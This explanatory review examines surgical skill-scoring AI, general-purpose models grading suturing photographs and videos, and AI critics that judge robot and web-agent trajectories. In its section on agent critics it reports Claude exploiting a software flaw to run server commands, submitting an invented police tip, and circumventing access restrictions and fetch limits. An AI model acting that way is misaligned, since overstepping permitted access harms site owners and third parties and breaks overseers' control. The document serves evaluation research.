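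The researchers tried two other remedies for needle handling at USC: adding more training clips, and first training the network on 8 million unlabeled surgical images. These improved the worst-off groups' results for underskilling by 3.7 and 7.7 percent but made overskilling worse by about 7 percent. A model can avoid marking down good work by scoring everyone higher, but it then also passes more poor work. TWIX improved the results for both underskilling and overskilling, by 3 and 4 percent. Mittermaier, Raza and Kvedar (2023), in *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications*, argue that it's unrealistic to expect a system to have no bias before anyone uses it, but nobody has established how large a gap would be acceptable.

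### Predicting recovery after prostate removal

Many patients don't recover erectile function after a prostate removal, so researchers can learn something from fewer operations than they would need for a rare complication. Three studies by overlapping teams tried to predict recovery after a year from video of the nerve-freeing step:

- Ma, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance*, divided operations into gestures, such as peeling tissue away or cutting with a heated instrument, and gave a model the whole sequence.
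- Ghaffar, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision for evaluating retraction of the neurovascular bundle during nerve-sparing prostatectomy*, measured how far surgeons stretched and tilted the bundle of nerves and blood vessels when they pulled it aside.
- Heard, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures and provides insights*, added where each gesture took place and what it was for.

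| Study | Patients | Hospitals | Patients in each test | AUROC for the comparison model | AUROC with the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 80 | 2 | 10 | 0.69 (clinical facts) | 0.77 (gestures) |
| Ghaffar and colleagues | 64 | 4 | 19 | 0.78 (clinical facts and number of pulls) | 0.83 (stretch measures added) |
| Heard and colleagues | 147 | 5 | 29 | 0.78 (gestures) | 0.85 (place and purpose added) |

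These improvements are less certain than they look. Ma and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.81 for their AUROC of 0.77, but they calculated it from 100 random splits of the same 80 patients. A standard formula based on the number of patients gives about 0.66 to 0.88, which includes the result for clinical facts alone. They also had a second team independently build a simpler model, whose AUROC rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. In the study by Ghaffar and colleagues, the best model's accuracy rose from 70 to 75 percent, which is one more correct prediction in a test set of that size.

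None of the three studies tested its model at a hospital left out of training. The newest study's 147 patients include the 80 from the first, so it doesn't independently confirm the first study's results. The two gesture studies split patients randomly between training and test sets, so the same surgeon's operations could appear in both, a form of data leakage. SAIS has been tested more rigorously, at two outside hospitals, but only against human ratings.

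The measurements still depend on people. Labeling the gestures in one video takes about 90 minutes, and in the stretch study people outlined the tissue by hand in 1,104 pairs of images.

Surgical rubrics reward economy of movement, and the gesture data can also be used to check whether it is linked to better recovery. Surgeons with at least 2,000 robotic operations used a median of 317 gestures for this step, while those with 100 to 1,999 used 530. Yet 43 percent of the more experienced surgeons' patients recovered, compared with 41 percent of the others'. Recovery also didn't clearly differ when all 80 operations were grouped by number of gestures. The study provides no evidence that using fewer gestures helped patients recover, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

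A simple list of good and bad gestures would be a poor basis for a score, because some gestures had opposite associations with recovery in the two groups of surgeons. Spreading tissue apart was associated with better recovery for patients of the less experienced surgeons and worse recovery for patients of the most experienced. The paper contradicts itself on heated cutting. Its results section reports that the less experienced surgeons' patients did better with more of it, but its discussion reports that they did better with less.

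Ghaffar and colleagues also had human skill ratings for the same operations, so their physical measurement can be compared directly with the ratings. The nerve bundle's visible area grew by an average of 20 percent during pulls in patients who recovered and 42 percent in those who didn't. Human ratings of tissue handling hardly differed between the two groups (medians of 2.61 and 2.56), and ratings of retraction, or how the surgeon pulled tissue aside, were slightly higher for the patients who didn't recover. The physical measurement seems to have detected something that the ratings missed. The study had only 64 patients, so the result needs repeating, especially because the 157-patient study *Surgical Performance Metrics for 1-Year Patient-Reported Outcomes After Radical Prostatectomy* did find a link between tissue-handling ratings and recovery.

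### Expert-looking motion and continence

Motion data from a robot needs no human labeling. In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Ueki, Hara and colleagues recorded 16 surgeons' hand positions once a second as the surgeons sewed the bladder to the urethra in 98 patients. A model using 25 measures calculated from these positions separated surgeons certified to supervise others from the rest with an AUROC of 0.89 when its training data included other operations by the same surgeons, but only 0.57 when it didn't.

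One simple measure, how often the left hand's speed peaked, did much better on unseen surgeons, with an AUROC of 0.87. Although it was the best measure for identifying experts, it was nearly useless for predicting whether patients were continent after surgery, with practically no relationship at three months and only a weak one at six (differences of 0.02 and 0.14 standard deviations, neither statistically significant).

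The paper's data are too weak to support what its title says about outcomes. Total hand movement had a correlation of 0.33 with blood loss, so it accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in blood loss. Several measures differed greatly between patients with and without a leak, but there were only five leaks, four of them among the 68 patients of certified surgeons. Those surgeons' patients were more often continent at three months (46 percent against 23 percent, p = 0.058), but by six months the rates were closer, at 59 and 53 percent.

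An earlier model by Hung and colleagues combined motion and clinical data to predict continence. The review *Role of Deep Learning in Prostate Cancer Management* reports that it used 79 patients and had a concordance index of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. UroToday's *The Quantified Surgeon* (2021) describes 508 features per operation and 100 patients with complete results. With five times as many features as patients, a model can easily find patterns that occur only by chance in the sample.

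### Training on ratings or on outcomes

Researchers who train a scoring model on human ratings have far more examples than those who train it on patient outcomes. The 78 operations at USC supplied 912 rated clips of needle handling but only 78 results for erectile function, because each patient has one result. To get more examples, the second team in the study by Ma and colleagues split each operation into runs of 20 gestures and labeled every run with the patient's result. Careful work therefore counted as an example of bad surgery if the patient did not recover erectile function.

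Patient outcomes differ between surgeons. *Evaluation of Patient- and Surgeon-Specific Variations in Patient-Reported Urinary Outcomes* (2021), a Michigan study, found that the share of patients with good urinary function three months after prostate removal ranged from 0 to 54.5 percent across surgeons, and that differences remained after adjustment for patients' risk factors. But much of the variation between individual patients is hard to predict. In *Predicting patient-reported outcomes following treatment for localized prostate cancer*, a model using patients' initial function, treatment and tumor explained only 15 percent of the variation in incontinence and 32 percent in sexual function.

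Even a perfect measure of skill could predict recovery only to a limited extent. Ma and colleagues cite research in which nearly 50 percent of top surgeons' patients recovered erectile function, compared with fewer than 20 percent of the lowest-ranked surgeons' patients. Suppose half of all patients have a surgeon with a 50 percent recovery rate and half have one with a 20 percent rate. A model that used only the surgeon's group, and always identified it correctly, would have an AUROC of about 0.66. A real measure could do better because a surgeon's technique also varies between operations. Still, an AUROC of 0.85 probably means that the model also detects differences between patients, or that the result is partly luck.

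In Heard and colleagues' model, movements by the bedside assistant were among the strongest signs that a patient would not recover. Assistants often step in to suck away blood or hold tissue aside, so these movements may just mark a difficult operation. A skill score built on this model could penalize surgeons for taking patients who bleed easily. An outcome model may not need information about the surgeon's actions. *Combination of deep learning and ensemble machine learning* used images taken during 101 prostate removals to predict continence, so that patients would know what to expect. Such a model's predictions could depend on the patient's anatomy, which would be fine for advising patients but wrong for grading surgeons.

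Motion data is a poor substitute for a record of how difficult each case was. In *Decoding surgical proficiency and complexity*, Shin, Fanta and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the complexity of 468 robotic hernia repairs by one surgeon and the surgeon's trainees. Predictions based on facts about the patient and hernia had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for predictions based on the robot's data alone. The surgeon also took on harder cases over the years, which could have hidden any improvement in skill.

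Training a model on patient outcomes doesn't fully prevent it from rewarding style either. If smooth surgeons have safer patients only because they work in better hospitals, the model will still learn to reward smoothness.

Researchers can also combine the two targets by collecting detailed human labels, checking which ones are related to outcomes, and training models on those. *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* took this approach. Blinded raters scored skill and errors in 30 operations to create training data for automated assessment, but 30 operations are too few to show reliably which labels are related to outcomes. Another possible target is a measurement of what happens to the tissue, such as how much the nerve bundle stretches. Each operation provides many such measurements, and they are closer to the injury surgeons want to avoid than a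 rating of how smoothly the hands moved.

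## General-purpose AI models as graders of surgical work

Few surgical courses have enough rated recordings to train an automated scorer. A course organizer could instead give a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, a rubric and a picture and ask for a score. The model has not been trained on the particular task, so it relies only on the rubric and its general knowledge. Developers often grade AI agents the same way. In surgery, researchers can check the model's scores against those of experts.

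### Ten photographs from a suturing course

Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, tried this at a course at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Five trainee eye surgeons each had ten minutes to sew up a 10-centimeter cut in pig tissue with one continuous thread, once before the course and once after. The researchers photographed the ten wounds and shuffled the pictures. A senior surgeon then scored them from 1 to 5 on eight items without knowing who had sewn each wound or when. Seven items covered specific features, such as how well the edges met, how evenly the stitches were spaced and whether the knots were secure, and the eighth was overall quality.

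Three AI models received the same photographs one at a time, along with the full rubric, and scored each photograph three times. The table shows the average for the seven specific items.

| Grader | Before the course | After the course | Change | Trainees who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.90 | 3.71 | +0.82 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.23 | 3.00 | +0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.79 | 3.00 | +0.21 | 3 of 5 |
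| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 2.89 | +0.19 | 5 of 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 recorded only about a quarter of the improvement the expert saw. Claude gave a 3, the midpoint of the scale, in 72 percent of its ratings and GPT-5.5 in 68 percent, compared with 39 percent for the expert. None of the models gave a 5 in 720 item scores. Vague wording in the rubric is an unlikely cause, because this rubric, unlike OSATS, described all five levels.

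Bunching did the most harm at the top of the scale. The expert scored one trainee highest both times, at 3.86 and then 4.57. Claude's scores for the same trainee fell from 3.14 to 3.00, and GPT-5.5's rose only from 3.00 to 3.05.

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the missed improvement to this bunching, but bunching can explain only part of the miss. GPT-5.5's item scores had a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.83 for the expert's. If GPT-5.5 had judged the wounds as the expert did but used a narrower range of scores, the expert's gain of 0.82 would have shrunk to about 0.53. It shrank to 0.19, so GPT-5.5 must also have missed or misjudged some of what the expert saw.

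Gemini came closest to the expert on the size of the gain, but its ranking of the ten photographs by average score matched the expert's least (a correlation of 0.45, against 0.55 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT-5.5). This may be because the researchers photographed the wounds after ten minutes, whether or not they were finished. If more of the early attempts were unfinished, a model could have told them from later ones by noticing the unsewn stretch, without judging the stitches well. The paper doesn't say how many wounds were unfinished.

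### Repeatability and validity

The models were very consistent from one run to the next, but they agreed poorly with the expert. The last row of this table uses the expert's published scores to show how an imaginary grader who gave every item a 3 would have done. That row is not from the study.

| Grader | Same result in all three runs | Exact match with expert | Within one point of expert | Weighted kappa |
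|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 33% | 82% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 42% | 91% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 36% | 90% | 0.23 |
| Always giving a 3 | 100% | 39% | 94% | 0 |

The imaginary grader is perfectly repeatable, matches the expert's score more often than two of the three models, and comes within one point of it more often than all three. But it would be useless, because it gives the best and worst wounds the same score. Only kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows this. The models' kappas were low but above zero, so their scores contained some information about the wounds.

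High repeatability depends partly on settings. The researchers set each model's "temperature" to 0, which makes it pick the most likely next word instead of choosing among several at random. A model that misreads a photograph will then usually misread it the same way again. Higher repeatability also didn't mean better grading. GPT-5.5 was the least repeatable, but its ranking of the wounds by overall quality was closest to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with about 0.65 for the other two models.

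Combining scores from different models might help more than running one model repeatedly. The models' ratings of overall quality correlated with one another at only 0.51 to 0.55, so the models were probably not all making the same mistakes. Mushtaq and colleagues did not test a combined score.

The study is too small to rank the models. With five trainees, its test of improvement cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if everyone improves, so no gain could have been statistically significant. If each trainee's score from GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would still have been a 1 in 32 chance of all five rising.

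Another weakness is that only one expert scored the wounds. This surgeon taught on the course and helped write the rubric, and may have applied it in ways that aren't written down. On average, the expert scored the wounds 0.45 to 0.73 points higher than the models did, and we can't tell whether the models scored too low or the expert too high. We also don't know how well a second expert would have agreed with the first. In the Dutch bile duct study, two surgical graders' totals had a correlation of only 0.26, lower than any of the correlations between these models and the expert.

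### Testing a grader on a known improvement

Mushtaq and colleagues argue that studies of AI graders should report, as a main result, whether the grader detects an improvement that is known to have happened. This is a good test for a grader that will track learning. A grader that gives everyone a 3 fails it, and differences in seniority can't explain the result because the test compares people with themselves.

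The test depends on how strong the evidence is that the trainees improved. That evidence was one expert's scores, which nobody checked against an independent measure, such as how firmly the wounds held. The study also had no control group, so the trainees may have improved just from doing the task twice. That makes it hard to credit the course, but it doesn't matter for testing the graders, which only requires that the improvement was real.

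A grader that rewarded only speed could pass this test, as it could in comparisons of novices with experts. A stricter test would add pairs of performances that differ only in style, as in the playback-speed experiments, and check that the grader reports no improvement.

### Two hundred blood vessel joins

*Vision-Capable LLMs in Microsurgery* (Esanu, Colosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, also on photographs. Microsurgeons with different levels of experience sewed chicken-leg arteries together end to end. The researchers slit open 200 of these joins and photographed them from the inside. Two panels of experienced microsurgeons scored each photograph, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements to produce the reference scores.

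Of the rubric's 12 items, six were counts, such as the number of gaps between stitches, and six were categories, such as whether thread lay inside the vessel. Some items had numerical definitions. For example, a "wide bite" was a stitch that entered the tissue more than 1.7 times as far from the edge as the typical stitch in that picture. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every picture three times, and the researchers used the middle count or the most common category.

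ChatGPT matched the experts exactly on 65.9 percent of scores and Gemini on 53.9 percent. (These averages appear to leave out one of the 12 items, the tension of the stitches. Including it would raise them to about 69 and 57 percent.) The results for individual items show how little such percentages can mean. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance:

| Item | ChatGPT: exact match | ChatGPT: alpha | Gemini: exact match | Gemini: alpha |
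|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tears | 99.5% | 0.000 | 99.0% | −0.003 |
| Thread inside the vessel | 73.8% | 0.394 | 67.8% | −0.132 |
| Gaps | 67.1% | 0.256 | 30.7% | −0.164 |
| Number of knots | 47.3% | 0.245 | 28.1% | −0.087 |
| Wide bites | 38.1% | 0.157 | 28.6% | −0.203 |

ChatGPT's agreement on tears was nearly perfect, yet alpha was zero. The published figures allow us to work out why. ChatGPT scored 194 pictures for tears and disagreed with the experts about one. In that picture, either ChatGPT or the experts reported a tear, and in the other 193 neither did. The observed disagreement is therefore 1 in 194. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pool all 388 scores, of which 387 are "no tears" and one is "one tear". Two scores drawn at random will include the odd one with a probability of 2/388, which is also 1 in 194. So

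alpha = 1 − (1/194) / (1/194) = 0

If ChatGPT and the experts had agreed on a tear in just one of the other pictures, alpha would have been about 0.66. ChatGPT reached 99.5 percent because tears were rare and it seldom reported them, so the figure isn't evidence that it can recognize one. The 73.8 percent for thread inside the vessel is lower but more informative, because alpha there was well above zero.

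Gemini's alpha was negative on all 12 items, so it agreed with the experts less often than random pairings of the scores would have. A model would produce this pattern if it guessed and its guesses were consistently too high or too low, and Gemini did tend to count too many knots. A clerical error that matched its scores to the wrong pictures could have a similar effect.

Esanu and colleagues also scored answers as correct if they differed from the experts' count by no more than one. This raised agreement on the counted items from 61 to 90 percent for ChatGPT and from 45 to 83 percent for Gemini, and they conclude that many of the errors were minor. That conclusion is too generous when most counts are small. On wide bites, Gemini met this looser standard 85 percent of the time even though its alpha was −0.203. A single gap may also be enough to make a join leak.

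### When a model declines to score

Both photograph studies let graders answer "not assessable". In the suturing study, models mostly used this option for knots, which a cropped photograph often doesn't show clearly. In the vessel study, Gemini almost never used it, but ChatGPT used it often and scored only 105 of the 200 pictures for wide bites.

The two models are hard to compare because ChatGPT's percentages leave out the pictures it declined to score, which were probably harder. If we count every refusal as a wrong answer, ChatGPT's overall match falls from 66 to about 57 percent, while Gemini's stays at about 54 percent. That method penalizes refusals too heavily, since a refusal is more useful than a guess. A training program could send the declined pictures to an expert.

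But the program would save time only if it could trust the remaining scores. On wide bites, ChatGPT declined to score nearly half the pictures and still matched the experts on only 38 percent of the rest. Any report on a grader that can decline cases should therefore give both its accuracy and the share of cases it scored.

### From photographs to video

In both studies, the models graded photographs of the finished product. A photograph can't show how roughly a surgeon handled the tissue or how many attempts a stitch took. Judging technique requires video, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model can do it.

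*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether planted text can mislead AI models, but it also reports how four models did without it. The models watched ten 30-second clips of gallbladder removals and rated the tissue handling as poor, acceptable or good. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 77 percent of the time, GPT-o4-mini-high 60 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43 percent and Qwen 2.5-VL 40 percent. Random guessing would average 33 percent.

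This was also an easy version of the task. The researchers chose only clips that human raters had scored as poor or excellent, so the models never had to recognize ordinary work. With only ten clips, even the best result has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 93 percent.

Models have often done better at recognizing objects than at making judgments. *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* tested models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro always identified the clips that surgeons place on vessels, but GPT-4o graded the severity of appendicitis correctly in only 40 percent of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in only 27 percent.

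A larger benchmark found that models had little ability to judge surgical skill. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models up to 16 still frames from a gallbladder removal, or from one phase of it, and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on a rubric similar to GOALS, the general scale for keyhole surgery. Always giving the most common score would have missed the human rating by an average of 0.63 points, and no model did better. The model with the smallest average error, 0.64, had a kappa of zero. The model with the highest kappa, 0.143, had a larger average error of 0.81. A developer who chose the model with the smallest error would have picked one that agreed with the human ratings no more often than expected by chance.

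The same benchmark tested whether models could judge if surgeons had exposed the anatomy safely before cutting (the critical view of safety). Three models gave the most common score for every criterion, which made them 71 percent accurate with a kappa of zero. Other models were too generous. GPT-4o-mini often marked criteria as met when the human raters did not, and its accuracy was 16 percent, about half what random answers would achieve. In practice, a grader that makes this mistake could approve an unsafe cut. These models can therefore fail by being too generous as well as by bunching at common scores, and a model that is harsh on one task may be lenient on another.

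Sixteen frames are a poor basis for judging movement, though. The reference skill ratings came from two students, with no published figure for how well they agreed. Many of the models were also small or old. The benchmark is better evidence that accuracy can be misleading than of what a strong model could do with a full video.

*SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of judging a process, although it covers resuscitation, not surgery. It contains 200 complete videos of medical students giving chest compressions, using a defibrillator and ventilating a dummy with a bag and mask. Two physicians scored the students on 33 steps and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.732. The best of the 12 AI models, GPT-5.2, had a kappa of only 0.048.

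The researchers then made the task easier in two ways:

- They asked only whether each step was correct. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.132. One model, Qwen3-Omni, gave the same answer for every step.
- They cut the videos into short clips, one for each step, so that models didn't have to find the relevant moment. The best kappa was still only 0.075.

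With these shorter clips, Gemini 3 Pro's total scores had a correlation of 0.331 with the physicians' totals, but its kappa for individual steps was only 0.015. Total scores can roughly track the quality of a performance even when the step scores are a poor guide to which steps went wrong. The totals might be good enough for sorting videos, but a student given the step scores as feedback would often practice the wrong steps.

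### Comparing models with a stopwatch

A model's scores can correlate clearly with experts' scores and still reflect something very simple. Cheng and colleagues built a model that reads a rubric's wording, so it can score items it never saw in training. Unlike the general-purpose models, it was trained on rated surgical videos, but only for two OSATS items, instrument handling and knowledge of the procedure. They then tested it on six other items in JIGSAWS, the dataset of practice tasks with a surgical robot.

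The model's scores had a rank correlation with the human totals of 0.27 for suturing and 0.25 for knot tying. Ranking the trials by duration alone, shortest first, gave higher correlations on both tasks, 0.34 for suturing and 0.72 for knot tying.

The comparison shows that speed alone can produce strong agreement with a human grader, although the faster surgeons may also have been better at tying knots. If a general-purpose model reached a correlation of 0.7 on this task, we would need to know whether its scores reflected anything besides how long the trial took. Studies of AI graders should therefore report the results of two very simple graders, one that always gives the most common score and one that uses only duration.

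### Giving models something to compare

The models in the suturing study scored each photograph separately. They had a description of excellent work but no picture of it, whereas the expert had spent years seeing other people's stitches. Mushtaq and colleagues suggest several remedies but did not test them.

The simplest way to reduce bunching in the scores may be to include example photographs for different scores in the prompt. Some evidence from older models supports this. Rau, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models on 17 surgical tasks and found that adding examples to the prompt improved performance up to threefold. Another option is to let a model score a whole series in one conversation, so that it can see the range of work. This could also reduce bunching, but a trainee's score might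 then depend on whose work came earlier in the series.

A course organizer could also show a model two photographs of the same trainee's work and ask which is better. The model then couldn't default to a middle score. This would help the organizer tell whether trainees had improved, but not whether any of them were good enough to operate. A model biased toward neat-looking work would still have that bias when comparing photographs.

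Stretching the scores afterward is easy and can undo bunching if the model has ranked the wounds correctly, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. Giving models reference material and an image tool hasn't helped much either. Zhang, Han and colleagues let 16 models search surgical textbooks, guidelines and tutorial videos and use a tool that outlines objects in the image. None improved significantly at rating skill on a set of difficult cases. When models judged the critical view of safety, guideline text sometimes led them to abandon a correct reading of the image.

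None of these studies used a model newer than May 2026, so current models may do better. Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that, for now, teachers who use such models for feedback should rely on the written comments rather than the scores, because the comments were specific even when the scores were nearly all 3s. But the study did not measure whether the comments were correct, and a specific comment about the wrong stitch could mislead a trainee more than a vague score.

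## AI critics that judge how agents carry out tasks

A model that grades a photograph of stitches evaluates only the finished product. Developers of AI agents also need to know how an agent did the work, because it can finish a task by doing something nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, did this on real websites. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and got around the obstacle instead of stopping.

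*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was a police tip Claude had invented. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

A check on the result could miss much of this, because data an agent got by working around a restriction can look the same as data it had permission to collect. The difference shows only in the trajectory. Agents produce many long trajectories, so developers use AI critics to read or watch them.

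### An early test on household videos

Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI model could spot bad behavior in tasks that still reached their goal. They collected 175 short videos of 51 household tasks. Most of the videos show a person using a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper. The researchers arranged the videos into 114 test cases, each with two videos of the same fault and one of the task done well. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model they tested in January 2024, looked at up to 30 frames per video and listed anything undesirable.

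In the faulty videos, GPT-4V caught 69 percent of the faults people marked (its recall), and 62 percent of its criticisms were valid (its precision). But it criticized almost all the good videos. The table shows how often each critic gave the right overall verdict. The last column, balanced accuracy, is the average of the other two. A critic that guesses, or that flags everything, would average 50 percent.

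| Critic | Faulty videos flagged | Good videos passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93% | 6% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, with people checking its facts | 78% | 98% | 88% |

GPT-4V was therefore no better than chance at telling whether a video contained a fault. Guan and colleagues still prefer it to Gemini as a critic because Gemini identified only 18 percent of the specific faults.

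Most of GPT-4V's mistakes were about what had happened rather than what counts as bad behavior. Of its 262 criticisms, 116 described something that didn't occur in the video. The researchers then had people tell GPT-4V which of the events it mentioned hadn't happened. Precision rose to 98 percent, but recall fell to 63 percent. GPT-4V usually deleted a criticism that contained a false detail, even if the criticism had also caught a real fault.

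The 98 percent is a best case, because the people doing the checking had watched the videos. Guan and colleagues suggest that force sensors, sound recordings or specialized vision models could do this checking, but they didn't build such a system. They also gave GPT-4 a written account of each faulty video instead of the images, and it correctly explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. This was an easier test, because a person had already picked out the important events. For example, one account mentions that the robot "spills some orange juice onto the table".

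A valid criticism may also be of little use to the robot. Only 69 percent of the criticisms that identified a fault explained the cause well enough for the robot to correct it. In one trial, the critic flagged that pasta sauce had dripped onto the counter as the robot moved a spoon from a jar to a bowl. The robot tried another route, but the sauce still dripped. The criticism didn't include the fix, which was to wait over the jar until the spoon stopped dripping.

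### Telling whether a robot succeeded

Much of the later work on robots addresses a simpler question, whether the robot did what it was told to do. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on this question with 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. About three-quarters of the recorded failures were neither staged nor edited. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

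The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks. This suggests that models would also struggle to judge how a task was carried out, because gentleness also depends largely on contact and force. Some of the collections include force measurements or sound, but the models received only the images.

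When the researchers cropped the picture to the area needed to judge the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by about 2 points. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of another model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it leaned toward declaring success when the images were ambiguous. More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. Other judges make the opposite mistake. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a system that generates video of robots, compared GPT-5's verdicts with human ones on 100 real clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 clips, a kappa of 0.56. It accepted only a tenth of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes. Its prompt allowed a success verdict only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may have made it strict.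 Developers therefore have to test the specific model and prompt they plan to use to find out whether the judge is too generous or too harsh.

*D&A* (2026) tries to reduce overly generous scoring by having the model first write a factual description of what happened in the video, then score that description against a rubric. This made the model less likely to credit failed attempts with progress. The method resembles the test in which GPT-4 judged written accounts, but here the model has to write the account itself, so it can still describe the video incorrectly.

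Developers can also train a model specifically to judge agents' work. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score 2,831 robot recordings from 1 (no progress toward the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). The model they trained, RoboReward 8B, came first, differing from the reference score by an average of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini differed by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, by 0.906.

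On FailBench, RoboReward 8B came seventh of 13, with a balanced accuracy of 0.62. The two tests asked for different kinds of answers, so their results don't directly conflict. But all five specially trained models that could be compared with the general models they were built from did worse than those models on FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on one robot dataset, but it averaged 0.69 on theirs. As with the scorers trained on cataract surgery, a judge's accuracy on its developers' own data can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

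### Scoring how well a robot moved

Like the FLORA rubric, those two benchmarks score only whether or how far the robot completed the task, not how well it moved. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) had people judge both the robots' success and the quality of their movements. Most of the OpenVLA model's successful attempts at picking up an object were high quality, but most of its successful attempts at moving one object near another were low quality, so similar success rates could hide large differences in quality.

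Developers can measure some of these differences directly. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight tasks for two-armed robots and measures the robot's behavior in addition to the usual success or failure.

AutoEval, from *Eval-Actions* (2026), is the nearest equivalent to an automated surgical skill scorer. It scores the quality of a robot's movements from video and a summary of its motion. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 with two versions of the reference scores. One version of AutoEval identified the source of a trajectory with 99.6 percent accuracy.

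That accuracy could be useful, but the quality scores may depend partly on recognizing the source. In the surgical dataset JIGSAWS, a model could predict skill by recognizing the surgeon. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the trajectories come from one source and half from another, and that every trajectory from the first is better than every one from the second. A model that recognized the source and gave all its trajectories the same score would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with true quality, even though it couldn't rank trajectories from the same source. Real sources probably overlap in quality, and the developers ran other checks, including a comparison with physical measurements alone. Calculating correlations separately for each source would show directly how much the scores depend on recognizing the source.

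AutoEval also acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully cover safety events, which may be the most important part of how a household robot carries out a task.

### Judging software agents

A software agent's trajectory consists of text and screenshots, so the judge doesn't have to interpret movement. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from agents that used web browsers to shop, post on forums and update workplace software. Six experts answered three questions about these trajectories:

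- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it repeat a series of actions without getting any closer to the goal?

A second expert labeled some of the trajectories and agreed with the first about success 89 percent of the time. The researchers compared 12 AI judges with the experts. None had a precision above 70 percent on success, so at least three in ten of the trajectories that each judge called successful were failures. A developer who used these verdicts to choose training examples for an agent would include many failures.

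Most web benchmarks use written rules instead of judges. The rules had higher precision than the judges, at 84 percent, but recognized only 56 percent of the real successes. For example, one rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, according to the experts, a judge based on GPT-4o, and the rules.

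| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's success rates were too high for every agent and the rules' were too low, but both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL 9 points below GPT-4o. The percentages fit about 78 tasks per agent, so the judge counted 41 successes for Qwen2.5-VL where the experts counted 26. If the judge had overestimated every agent by the same amount, its ranking would have matched the experts'.

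Judging success is only part of the job. Lù and colleagues also published results on the other two questions for a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. These figures are for the version that read a text description of the final web page:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Side effects | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Repetition | 78.6% | 46.4% |

The judge missed more than half of the trajectories with pointless repetition, and it was only slightly more precise than random flagging at detecting side effects. The published recall figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test trajectories having side effects. About 6.5 percent of randomly flagged trajectories would therefore have them, compared with 7.2 percent of those the judge flagged. It caught 51 of the 72 by flagging about 700 trajectories, nearly two-thirds of the total. A person reviewing everything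 it flagged would save little time and still miss 21 cases.

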